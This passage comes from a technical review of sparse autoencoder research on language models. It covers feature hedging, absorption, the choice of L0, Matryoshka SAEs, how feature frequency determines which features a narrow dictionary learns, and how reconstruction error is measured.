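| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only the first feature |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | A positive part of the second |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | A positive part, unless the L1 penalty was high |
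| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative part |

In the independent case, the learned feature was correct, but the missing feature entered the bias with a size of 0.2, exactly its frequency, so the SAE added a fifth of the missing feature to every output. In the hierarchical case, the learned directions in both the encoder and the decoder were about a quarter as similar to the second feature as to the first. The eigenvector calculation gives a ratio of 0.24 for these frequencies.

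A sparsity penalty helps only when the mixing makes the learned feature fire more often. With positive correlation, the encoder contains a positive part of the second feature, so the learned feature also fires when only the second is active. The penalty increases with this extra firing, and raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing. A stronger penalty didn't help in a hierarchy, where the second feature is never active alone, or when the encoder contained a negative part of the second feature, because the mixing causes no extra firing in either case.

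SAEs with two learned features recovered both true features exactly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even at the low penalty. In these cases, the mixing happened because the SAE was too narrow. A hierarchical pair is harder to separate, because a wider SAE may replace hedging with feature absorption, in which the general feature fails to fire alongside the specific one.

### Many small mixtures

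A real learned feature may have thousands of missing features mixed into it, so even small parts matter. If it contains its own true feature at full size and each of several perpendicular missing features at size $\beta_m$, its similarity to the true one is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_m \beta_m^2}}.$$

If a hundred missing features each contribute to a learned direction at a tenth of full size, the direction's cosine similarity with the feature it is labeled for falls to 0.71. The label might still be accurate, because no single missing feature would be prominent, but half of the direction's squared length would come from the missing features.

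Negative correlations are probably very common in language, since most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature with a negative component of Harry Potter. Adding such a direction to a model's activations to make it write about French poetry would also push it slightly away from Harry Potter. Chanin and colleagues suspect that such mixing is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than simple supervised methods at detecting concepts and steering models.

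Because correlations have this effect, synthetic tests with independent features can make SAEs look better than they are. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, therefore includes correlated features and trees of features in which a specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is.

### Replacing the squared error

If the squared error causes hedging, a different measure of error might prevent it. The *Feature Hedging* post tried the length of the error without squaring it. With the original dog and poodle frequencies, the average length is

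$$\frac{0.3\,t + 0.1\,(1-t)}{\sqrt{1+t^2}} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The harm from mixing now also grows in proportion to $t$ and is three times the benefit, so the exact dog direction is best. This holds only because the dog feature is active alone more often than with the poodle feature. If the frequencies are reversed, mixing is better again.

The unsquared loss can have several local minima, so training began with the squared error and then switched to the unsquared loss, a method called snap loss. With one learned feature and two true ones, snap loss recovered the correct direction in the hierarchical, positively correlated and anti-correlated cases. In a larger test with 20 true features and five learned ones, it greatly reduced the mixing when the 15 features meant to be missing were each active on about 10% of inputs, but not when they were each active on 15%. It also failed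 when a general feature was never active without one of its 14 specific features.

On SAEs for language models, snap loss made no clear difference to reconstruction or to benchmark scores. The researchers conclude that hedging in real models is either very strong or too weak to notice, but these scores don't show which.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

Researchers can look for mixing in a real model by adding dictionary entries for some of the missing features and checking what is removed from the old learned directions. If an old direction contains part of a missing feature, training should remove that part once the feature has its own entry.

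The *Feature Hedging* post describes an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that grew from 64 to 512 learned features, 64 at a time. About 40 to 50% of the change in the old directions lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions.

In the later paper, Chanin and colleagues turned this into a measure called the hedging degree. They first train an SAE with $L$ learned features on 250 million tokens. They then make two copies, add $N$ new features to one of them, and train both on another 250 million. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two versions of old direction $i$, the hedging degree is

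$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\|\Big).$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ projects the change onto the span of the new directions, and $P_{\text{random}}$ projects it onto the span of $N$ random ones. Continuing to train the copy without new features controls for changes due only to longer training. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption should alter the encoder of an old general feature but not its decoder.

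With 64 new features, the hedging degree fell as SAE width increased from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero. It was especially high at widths of 4,096 and below. Layer and L0 affected it much less than width did. SAEs with an L1 penalty had a lower hedging degree than BatchTopK SAEs, possibly because the penalty discourages positive mixing.

The drop in hedging degree at larger widths may overstate the improvement. Adding 64 features to a dictionary of 128 increases its width by half, while adding them to one of 65,536 increases it by a tenth of a percent. The measure detects mixing only with the features that the new entries learn, and in a wide SAE these may be a tiny share of the missing features. At a width of 8,192, the hedging degree kept rising until the researchers had added about 250 features, so adding 64 captured only part of the effect. The results are good evidence that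 mixing occurs at every width tested, but they don't show how much of a typical direction it accounts for.

Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature fired on references to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. Among the existing features, the one whose direction lost the largest component along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to CSS files. Because "rel" also appears in other links, it relates to CSS references much as dogs relate to poodles. In this one example, the largest change occurred where the theory predicts.

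### When a common combination displaces a rare feature

The sparsity penalty can also produce mixed directions. Chanin and colleagues credit Demian Till with arguing in 2024 that SAEs may increase sparsity by inventing features, such as one for "red triangle" in addition to "red" and "triangle". The invented feature takes up a dictionary entry that could have represented a rare true feature.

Suppose an SAE has three dictionary entries and the data has three perpendicular true features. Features A and B are common and often occur together, while C is rare. The SAE can reproduce every input by giving each feature its own entry. It can also learn "A without B", "B without A" and "A with B", and leave out C. It then needs only one active entry instead of two when A and B occur together.

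An encoder with a ReLU can produce this second description. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of A and B, both 0 or 1, the three scores can be

$$x_1 - x_2, \qquad x_2 - x_1, \qquad x_1 + x_2 - 1.$$

Exactly one of the three learned features is positive whenever A or B is active. Their decoder directions are A, B and the sum of A and B, so the third feature has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the other two.

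Suppose the SAE pays a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature. If A and B occur together on a share $q$ of inputs and C is active on a share $p$, the second dictionary saves $\lambda q$ on the combination. It also saves $\lambda p$ by never representing C, but adds an error of $p$. It therefore has the lower loss when

$$\lambda q > (1 - \lambda)\,p.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the combination has to be more than nine times as common as the rare feature to displace it. For example, two features that occur together on 5% of inputs could displace one that is active on 0.5%.

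The most direct response is to lower the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the combination would have to be more than 99 times as common. But a low penalty lets the SAE describe each input with many features, which weakens the pressure to match single true features. There may be no penalty value that avoids both problems.

A fourth entry would let the SAE learn C if A and B always occur in the same proportion. If the proportion varies, the SAE could instead use the extra entry for a second mixture, such as two parts A to one part B. A real model has many common combinations of features, so these could take up a lot of extra width before the SAE learns the rare features.

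At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every distinct activation could describe each input exactly with a single active feature, but it would reveal nothing about the input's parts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that, under the standard loss with an L1 penalty, an unrealistically wide dictionary does learn a separate feature for each direction that occurs in the data. Splitting too finely may still be better than splitting too coarsely, since researchers can study the pieces and group them, but this doesn't help with a rare feature that is missing from all the pieces.

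Training may not always find the combinations. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary has to meet. Sparse, independent features meet the condition on how features relate to one another, whatever the angle between their directions, and a dictionary with an entry for each feature is stable in small experiments. These conditions only concern small changes to a dictionary, so a very different dictionary full of combinations could have a lower loss. But training that starts near the true features might never reach it.

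One could also add a penalty for similar decoder directions, which would discourage an entry halfway between A and B. The full calculation covers every pair of entries, so it takes a lot of compute in a wide dictionary. The penalty would also push apart the directions for true features that are similar, and the vectors for related tokens suggest that there are many such features.

### Too few active features

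An SAE can also mix true features when its dictionary has room for all of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular true features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with five learned features and an L0 of 2 found all the true features. When they started another SAE at this correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away, and the learned features for the other four each picked up a positive component of the first. With negative correlations, they picked up a negative component, and with no correlations, the features did not mix.

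The cause resembles hedging. When more true features are active than the L0 allows, the SAE has to leave some out, which has the same effect on that input as if the dictionary lacked them. A learned feature that still fires can reduce the error by including part of a feature that is often left out.

In a larger test with 50 true features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, and here that comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

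The paper proves that if an SAE without biases has to leave out active features, small changes toward a mixture lower the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary. The proof requires only that the features occur together, so it doesn't explain why uncorrelated features don't mix in the experiments. It also predicts only positive mixing, so it doesn't explain the negative mixing in the experiments. The biases probably explain both results, as they do when the SAE has only one learned feature.

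An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many learned features stayed correct. An L0 that was too low affected all of them. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 recovered the true features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong directions at the end.

The best L0 depends on width, because a narrower dictionary has fewer features to activate. When an SAE had only 25 entries for the 50 true features, its directions were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even then, the SAE mixed in some of the missing features, so correcting the L0 removes one source of mixing but not the one due to width.

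To find a suitable L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If many learned features contain parts of the same true feature, their directions become more alike. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the analysis suggests an L0 of about 200 to 250, which is roughly where the learned features were best at detecting labelled concepts. Most public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, so their features may be mixed both because the dictionary is too small and because L0 is too low.

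This can be true despite the finding that L0 has little effect on the hedging degree. The hedging degree measures what old features lose when missing ones are added to the dictionary, so it can easily miss mixing between features that are both already there.

### Matryoshka autoencoders as a partial remedy

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might consist of the first 128 learned features, the next of the first 512, and so on up to the full width. Training requires each dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the entries that come after it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced this design to combat absorption. Since the smaller dictionaries lack the later, more specific features, a general feature can't stay inactive while a specific one represents its part of the activation.

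*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had much less absorption and feature splitting on benchmarks than other types, with competitive reconstruction. However, the nested dictionaries take more compute to train, and different training runs don't reliably produce the same features.

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are also narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. The *Feature Hedging* post tested this on the synthetic data from the original Matryoshka SAE work, with 20 true features and nested dictionaries of sizes 3, 12 and 20. The three innermost learned features corresponded to the three general features, but each also contained parts of the more specific features below it.

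Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging and absorption push the encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds part of the specific feature to the general one, and absorption subtracts part of it. They therefore gave each nested dictionary its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda\, S_m\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ learned features and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. Equal weights give an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and a weight on the full dictionary alone gives an ordinary SAE.

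The researchers tried this with one general feature and three specific ones, each active on 15% of the inputs where the general feature was active. The inner dictionary had one entry. That entry contained positive parts of the specific features when the inner weight was very high, and negative parts when it was zero. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled. Training started at the correct solution, so the test shows whether training stays there, but not whether it would reach that solution from another starting point.

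A good weight is harder to find when the specific features differ in frequency. With frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight was right for all three. The best was about 0.17, but the general feature still contained a little of the most common specific feature, and absorption still affected the rarest.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 learned features and five nested dictionaries. They set each inner dictionary's weight to a constant factor times the weight of the next larger one, and trained ten SAEs for each factor. SAEs with a factor of about 0.75, which gives the innermost dictionary a weight of 0.32, did better than both ordinary SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on Targeted Probe Perturbation, feature splitting and concept detection, and also kept absorption low.

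The gain on Targeted Probe Perturbation is hard to interpret because that benchmark behaves inconsistently on synthetic data with missing features. On a related benchmark, which tests how well an SAE separates two entangled concepts, larger factors scored better, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the difference. They suggest learning a separate balance for each learned feature but didn't test this.

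## Which features a narrow dictionary keeps

When a dictionary has too few entries to represent every true feature well, training should fill it first with features that fire often and strongly, because an entry for one of these removes more squared error than an entry for a rare or weak feature. Experiments on language models broadly confirm this.

### What an entry is worth

Suppose a true feature is perpendicular to all the others, is active on a share $p$ of inputs, and always has strength $s$. Without an entry, it adds $ps^2$ to the average squared error. An entry of its own removes that error, but the SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ each time the entry fires. The entry therefore lowers the loss by

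$$p\,(s^2 - \lambda).$$

When the penalty is small, a feature twice as strong as another is worth as much if it occurs a quarter as often. A feature with $s^2$ below $\lambda$ isn't worth a dictionary entry, however often it occurs.

The SAE's bias can supply a missing feature's average, which reduces the error to $p(1-p)s^2$. This hardly matters for rare features, but a missing feature active on 90% of inputs now adds no more error than one with the same $s$ active on 10%. An entry for a feature also reduces the error less if other entries already reconstruct part of that feature.

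Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, used this reasoning to predict how loss changes with width. In their simplest case, all features have the same strength and are perpendicular, and each entry represents only one feature. The loss is then lowest when an SAE of width $m$ learns the $m$ most common features. If the feature at rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the remaining loss falls as $m^{-a}$, a power law like the ones researchers see when they widen SAEs. Real SAEs break these assumptions because true features overlap and hedging makes one entry represent several features.

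Common features with more than one dimension could also upset the order. Two pairs of opposite directions can reproduce any point on a circle, but Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE with an L1 penalty can lower its loss slightly more by using dozens of entries, each for a short arc. Those extra entries might lower the loss more than entries for rare features would. In a simulation with one common feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million entries learned only 3 million features. However, when the points varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if the feature varied in strength, adding entries stopped helping at about two per dimension. The researchers don't know which case is typical of real models.

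### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) provided the first large-scale evidence. They trained three SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Each SAE had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. Many entries in the wider SAEs were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

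| Width | Dead | Alive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

To test whether a dictionary had learned a feature for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that responded most strongly to the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. For Feynman, an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists would count only if it added something like "especially Richard Feynman".

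"Scaling Monosemanticity" uses the boroughs of London to test how completely SAE features cover what a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the widest SAE the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. How often a concept appears in the training text may help explain which features were missing. Chemical elements that came up often almost always had a feature, while those that came up rarely or never did not.

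The researchers then measured the effect of frequency for elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category. For each SAE, the chance that a concept had a learned feature rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive learned features}}.$$

Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of alive features made the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincide. The widest SAE has eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many alive features, so its frequency threshold for learning a concept is only about four times lower. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features.

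Templeton and colleagues suggest that Zipf's law may explain the rule. Under that law, the $n$th most common concept is $1/n$ as common as the most common one. If a dictionary adds concepts in order of frequency, the threshold would therefore fall in inverse proportion to the number of alive features. Zipf's law alone doesn't explain why the threshold times the number of alive features is about 1, because that product also depends on how common the top concepts are.

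The SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's own training text, which makes the results harder to interpret. An SAE might lack a feature for a rare element because it had no room for one or because Claude never formed one. The boroughs support the first explanation, since Claude had clearly learned about them, but Claude might represent some boroughs as combinations of other features. In a similar example from the researchers, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

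More width may not help without more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features.

For a dictionary of 16,384 alive features, the rule gives a threshold of about one occurrence in 16,000 tokens. If token frequencies in GPT-2 small follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, only about 1,400 of its 50,257 tokens are that common. This estimate is rough at best, because it applies the rule to a different model and to a width 64 times smaller than any in the study. It also doesn't fit the most common words, which rarely had single-token features in the SAEs that Cho and colleagues searched.

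### Frequency in later experiments

Frequency matters for image models too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched learned features to labelled traits in photographs, including some of birds. Purple underparts were a rare trait, and none of the four images retrieved for that match showed them.

How often a learned feature fires may also affect what it learns. In controlled experiments reported in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) found that a learned feature reliably matches a single true feature when it fires about as often as that true feature occurs.

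Frequency may also help explain why good reconstruction is a poor guide to how many true features an SAE has found. In one synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Zipf's law alone can produce a similar gap. If the frequencies of 3,200 features follow it, the most common 8% account for 71% of all occurrences. This doesn't prove that frequency caused the gap in the test.

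### A uniqueness theorem

The frequency rule was observed in one language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives a similar order of learning from the linear representation hypothesis. It builds on the framework of Garg and colleagues, in which a model must both store features as directions and keep them recoverable from the activation.

They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ out of $N$ true features, with nonnegative strengths and directions $w_i$ of length 1. They also assume that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

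$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i w_i\Big\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. In words, no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. As in compressed sensing, only one list of at most $K$ active features can then produce a given activation.

Their first theorem adds the assumption that every set of $K$ features occurs together on some possible inputs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Now take any other dictionary that meets the same non-cancellation condition and reproduces every activation exactly. Let $N'$ be its width and $K'$ the largest number of entries it uses on one input. The theorem shows that $K'$ can't be smaller than $K$, and that

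$$N' < N \quad\text{implies}\quad K' \ge 2K.$$

If the other dictionary has the same width and uses the same number of entries, it must be the original dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues therefore call the true features atomic.

A dictionary of features is like a vocabulary. Someone who usually sees trees beside sidewalks might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would then need to combine "sidewalktree" with a second word, "nosidewalk".

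The theorem assumes that atomic features exist and shows that they are unique if its other assumptions also hold. One demanding assumption is that every combination of active features is possible. With 4,096 features of which eight are active, there are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ combinations. The theorem also covers only exact dictionaries, while a narrow SAE always leaves some error.

### The recovery principle

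Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers dictionaries that are too narrow to be exact. They call it the recovery principle: as the dictionary gets wider, it recovers more and more of the true features, starting with the most common. The theorem makes these assumptions about the data and the SAE:

- Exactly $K$ true features are active on each input.
- Whenever one feature is active, any other given feature is absent with at least a fixed probability $\rho$.
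- Strengths lie between 0 and 1 and are spread over that whole range, without gaps or sharp peaks.
- The SAE uses at most $K$ entries per input, its directions also meet the non-cancellation condition, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. For a dictionary of width $m$, define

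$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{N} p_j,$$

which is the average number of active features outside the $m$ most common. The SAE then recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the width or on the number of true features. Recovery means that some learned feature points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof compares two errors. A dictionary of the $m$ most common features has an average squared error of at most $K\,T(m)$, so a well-trained SAE's error can't be much larger. An SAE that gets feature $i$ wrong has an error of at least a constant times $p_i$. If $p_i$ is large enough compared with $T(m)$, a well-trained SAE can't get feature $i$ wrong. The theorem orders features by frequency alone because their strengths all share the same range.

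As an example, suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-2}$. Then $T(m)$ is proportional to about $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad i \le \sqrt{m/C}.$$

At a width of 16,384, the theorem guarantees the 128 most common features if $C$ is 1, or under 1% of the dictionary. If $C$ is 100, it guarantees only 12. The result also depends heavily on how fast frequencies fall. With $C = 1$ and an unlimited number of true features, the guarantees are roughly:

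| Frequency proportional to | Guaranteed at width 16,384 | Guaranteed at width 131,072 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $i^{-1.2}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $i^{-1.5}$ | 16 | 32 |
| $i^{-2}$ | 128 | 362 |
| $i^{-3}$ | 813 | 3,251 |

Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 and 100,000 true features, a dictionary of width 16,384 has no guaranteed features. Michaud and colleagues measured how firing frequencies fall with rank in two public SAEs for Google's Gemma models and found exponents of only 0.74 and 0.57. Learned features may not have the same frequencies as true ones, but these figures give no reason to expect an exponent as high as 2.

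The proof also requires the constant $C$ to be larger than $32K(8K)^{K-1}$, which is about $10^{15}$ for $K = 8$. Taken literally, the theorem guarantees nothing at any practical width. Its main use is to predict a pattern that researchers can test.

In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the common features than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 true features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs of several widths. In one setting, the weights that determined how often features occurred fell as $i^{-1.6}$, and 94 to 96% of the learned features in SAEs with widths from 128 to 2,048 had a counterpart with closely matching activations in every wider SAE. At a width of 2,048, the formula with $C = 1$ would guarantee only about two dozen features. When the researchers set the SAEs' limit on active features far below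 eight, the firing patterns became much less stable.

### Features that persist across widths

If the recovery principle holds for real models, wider SAEs should keep many of the features that narrower ones learn. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, here with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, so that software can find texts with similar meanings. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors per model, doubling the width at each step from 512 to 131,072. They raised the number of active features from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest.

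They counted a learned direction as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. No two directions could share a match. For three of the Gemini SAEs, they also trained a second SAE of the same width from a different random seed.

| Width | Number of larger SAEs | Gemini: matched in the second SAE | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
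| 512 | 8 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At a width of 4,096, retraining an SAE of the same width with a new seed reproduced only 87% of the directions, so 73% persisting in all five larger SAEs is high. At 32,768, most of the directions that failed to persist might not have survived a change of seed either. The narrowest SAE learned nearly the same directions from a new seed, but larger SAEs dropped many of them. This would make sense if those directions were stable mixtures of true features, which hedging produces most strongly in narrow dictionaries.

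Other ways of comparing the SAEs gave somewhat lower figures. When the researchers matched features by how closely their activations correlated, 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features at width 4,096 persisted. When they retrained the 4,096-wide SAEs with 128 active features, 59% of the Gemini directions and 64% of the Nemotron directions persisted.

Persistent features also tended to be more common, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with widths of 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent feature had about an 80 to 92% chance of firing strongly on more texts than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. The link was weaker in the narrowest SAEs.

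A similarity of 0.7 is far too high to occur by chance, since the closest of 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.09. But it allows about half of a direction's squared length to differ, so a direction that includes small parts of many missing features can still count as a match. SAEs of every width can also make the same mistake, such as merging two features that always occur together. Persistence therefore supports the theory but doesn't prove that a learned direction is a true one.

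The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of width 16,384 on the full collection, on its datasets with and without Wikipedia text, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26 and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of SAEs, and features common in both sets of texts were again the most likely to match. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most, matched at most 15% of the time and usually almost never.

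### Parent features that disappear and return

The recovery principle assumes that any feature is sometimes absent when another is present. Hierarchies break this assumption, since a text about cats is always also about pets. Peng and colleagues therefore prove another version for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the family is common enough, a wide enough SAE learns one feature that fires with the parent and a separate feature for each child that fires with that child.

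This version guarantees the firing patterns but not the directions, because the data doesn't determine them. If the parent has strength $f_1$ and direction $w_1$, and the child has strength $f_2$ and direction $w_2$, then for any $t \ge 0$,

$$f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 = (f_1 + t f_2)\,w_1 + f_2\,(w_2 - t w_1).$$

Both sides give the same activation with the same features active, so an SAE could learn either set of directions.

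The theory gives a surprising prediction about width. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" are equally common, that "pet" is active with both, and that all three directions are perpendicular. With one entry for the family, the best direction is

$$\frac{2 w_{\text{pet}} + w_{\text{cat}} + w_{\text{dog}}}{\sqrt 6},$$

and it fires for every pet. With two entries, the SAE can reproduce both cases exactly with "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", but then nothing fires for all pets. With three entries, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. The parent feature therefore disappears at the middle width, through feature splitting, and returns at the largest.

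Peng and colleagues found examples of this pattern in the Gemini SAEs when they tested words by their first letters. The table shows how often the learned feature closest to "words starting with a" fired on four groups of those words.

| Width | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
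| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate features covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Each feature's direction contained about a third of the general "a" direction from the widest SAE. The dictionary therefore still contained the general "a" direction, but spread across these narrower features.

The researchers also tested countries and their continents, as well as species and the larger groups they belong to. For each category, they chose the single learned feature that detected it best and tested that feature on new examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, average accuracy was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

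Width may not be the main reason that the parent features return. The wider SAEs also had more active features, and the dip in the "a" feature disappeared when the researchers gave the narrower SAEs as many active features as the widest. In the pet example, the two-entry dictionary uses one active feature per input, while the three-entry dictionary uses two. A very low limit on active features can therefore favor combining the parent with its children, even when the SAE has room for all three.

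Dorrell reaches a less hopeful result for SAEs with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, a learned feature cannot fire only when another does unless both point in the same direction. For example, a "labrador" entry that fires only alongside a "dog" entry is unstable, because an entry combining the two would lower the penalty. Dorrell found no pair that broke this condition among 3,700 active features in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

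By contrast, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their widest Gemini SAE, such as "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". The results are compatible, because these pairs only require the parent to be active on at least about 70% of the texts where the child is. The two types of SAE also differ, since an L1 penalty increases the loss whenever a second feature is active, while a TopK SAE adds no penalty as long as the number of active features stays within its limit. More width may therefore restore parent features in a TopK SAE with a high limit, but not in an SAE with a strong L1 penalty.

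### Narrow features as mixtures of wider ones

Peng and colleagues call a learned direction that combines several true ones a molecule. To look for molecules in narrow SAEs, they used the directions in the widest SAE as stand-ins for the true features. One example is a feature in the 4,096-wide Gemini SAE that responds to several meanings of "transform". Its largest components were:

| Feature in the 131,072-wide SAE | Amount in the narrow feature's direction |
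| --- | --- |
| The word "transform" and its general meaning | 0.68 |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.20 |
| Change | 0.17 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.16 |
| Combined mathematical transformations | 0.06 |

The full fit used 17 directions and captured about 95% of the squared length. Random directions would have captured only about an eighth, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But the sizes of the components don't predict when the narrow feature fires. It fires on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, the two sides in the Transformers franchise, but fails to fire on many texts about change, although the components for these two topics are nearly the same size.

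The example doesn't prove that the wider SAE's features are more basic, because decomposition can also work in the other direction. Bussmann and Leask's meta-SAE broke wide-SAE features such as "Albert Einstein" into parts that resembled a narrower SAE's features. The claim that wider SAEs' features are closer to atomic rests more on evidence that common features persist and signs that related directions separate as dictionaries grow. Among the Gemini features for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072, although the number of active features also doubled.

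Peng and colleagues think that the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs still contain many molecules. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If these features have similar directions because each includes a shared "San Francisco" part, the sparsity penalty was probably too strong for the SAEs to represent that part separately. Nobody has tested this by retraining those SAEs with a weaker penalty. The evidence for the theory comes from vectors that summarise whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test it.

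## What remains in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, contains whatever part of the missing features the SAE fails to rebuild. A large error doesn't prove that many features are missing, though, because the SAE can also get the strength of a learned feature slightly wrong, and an activation may contain structure that no short sum of directions can reproduce.

### Two measures of the error

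Researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE no better than the mean scores 1.

A low FVU can hide a large error. In the middle layers of many models, a few huge activations put most of the variance along a single direction, which an SAE reproduces almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the FVU outside it is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported FVU. In GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97, so the FVU outside the direction is about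 33 times the reported one.

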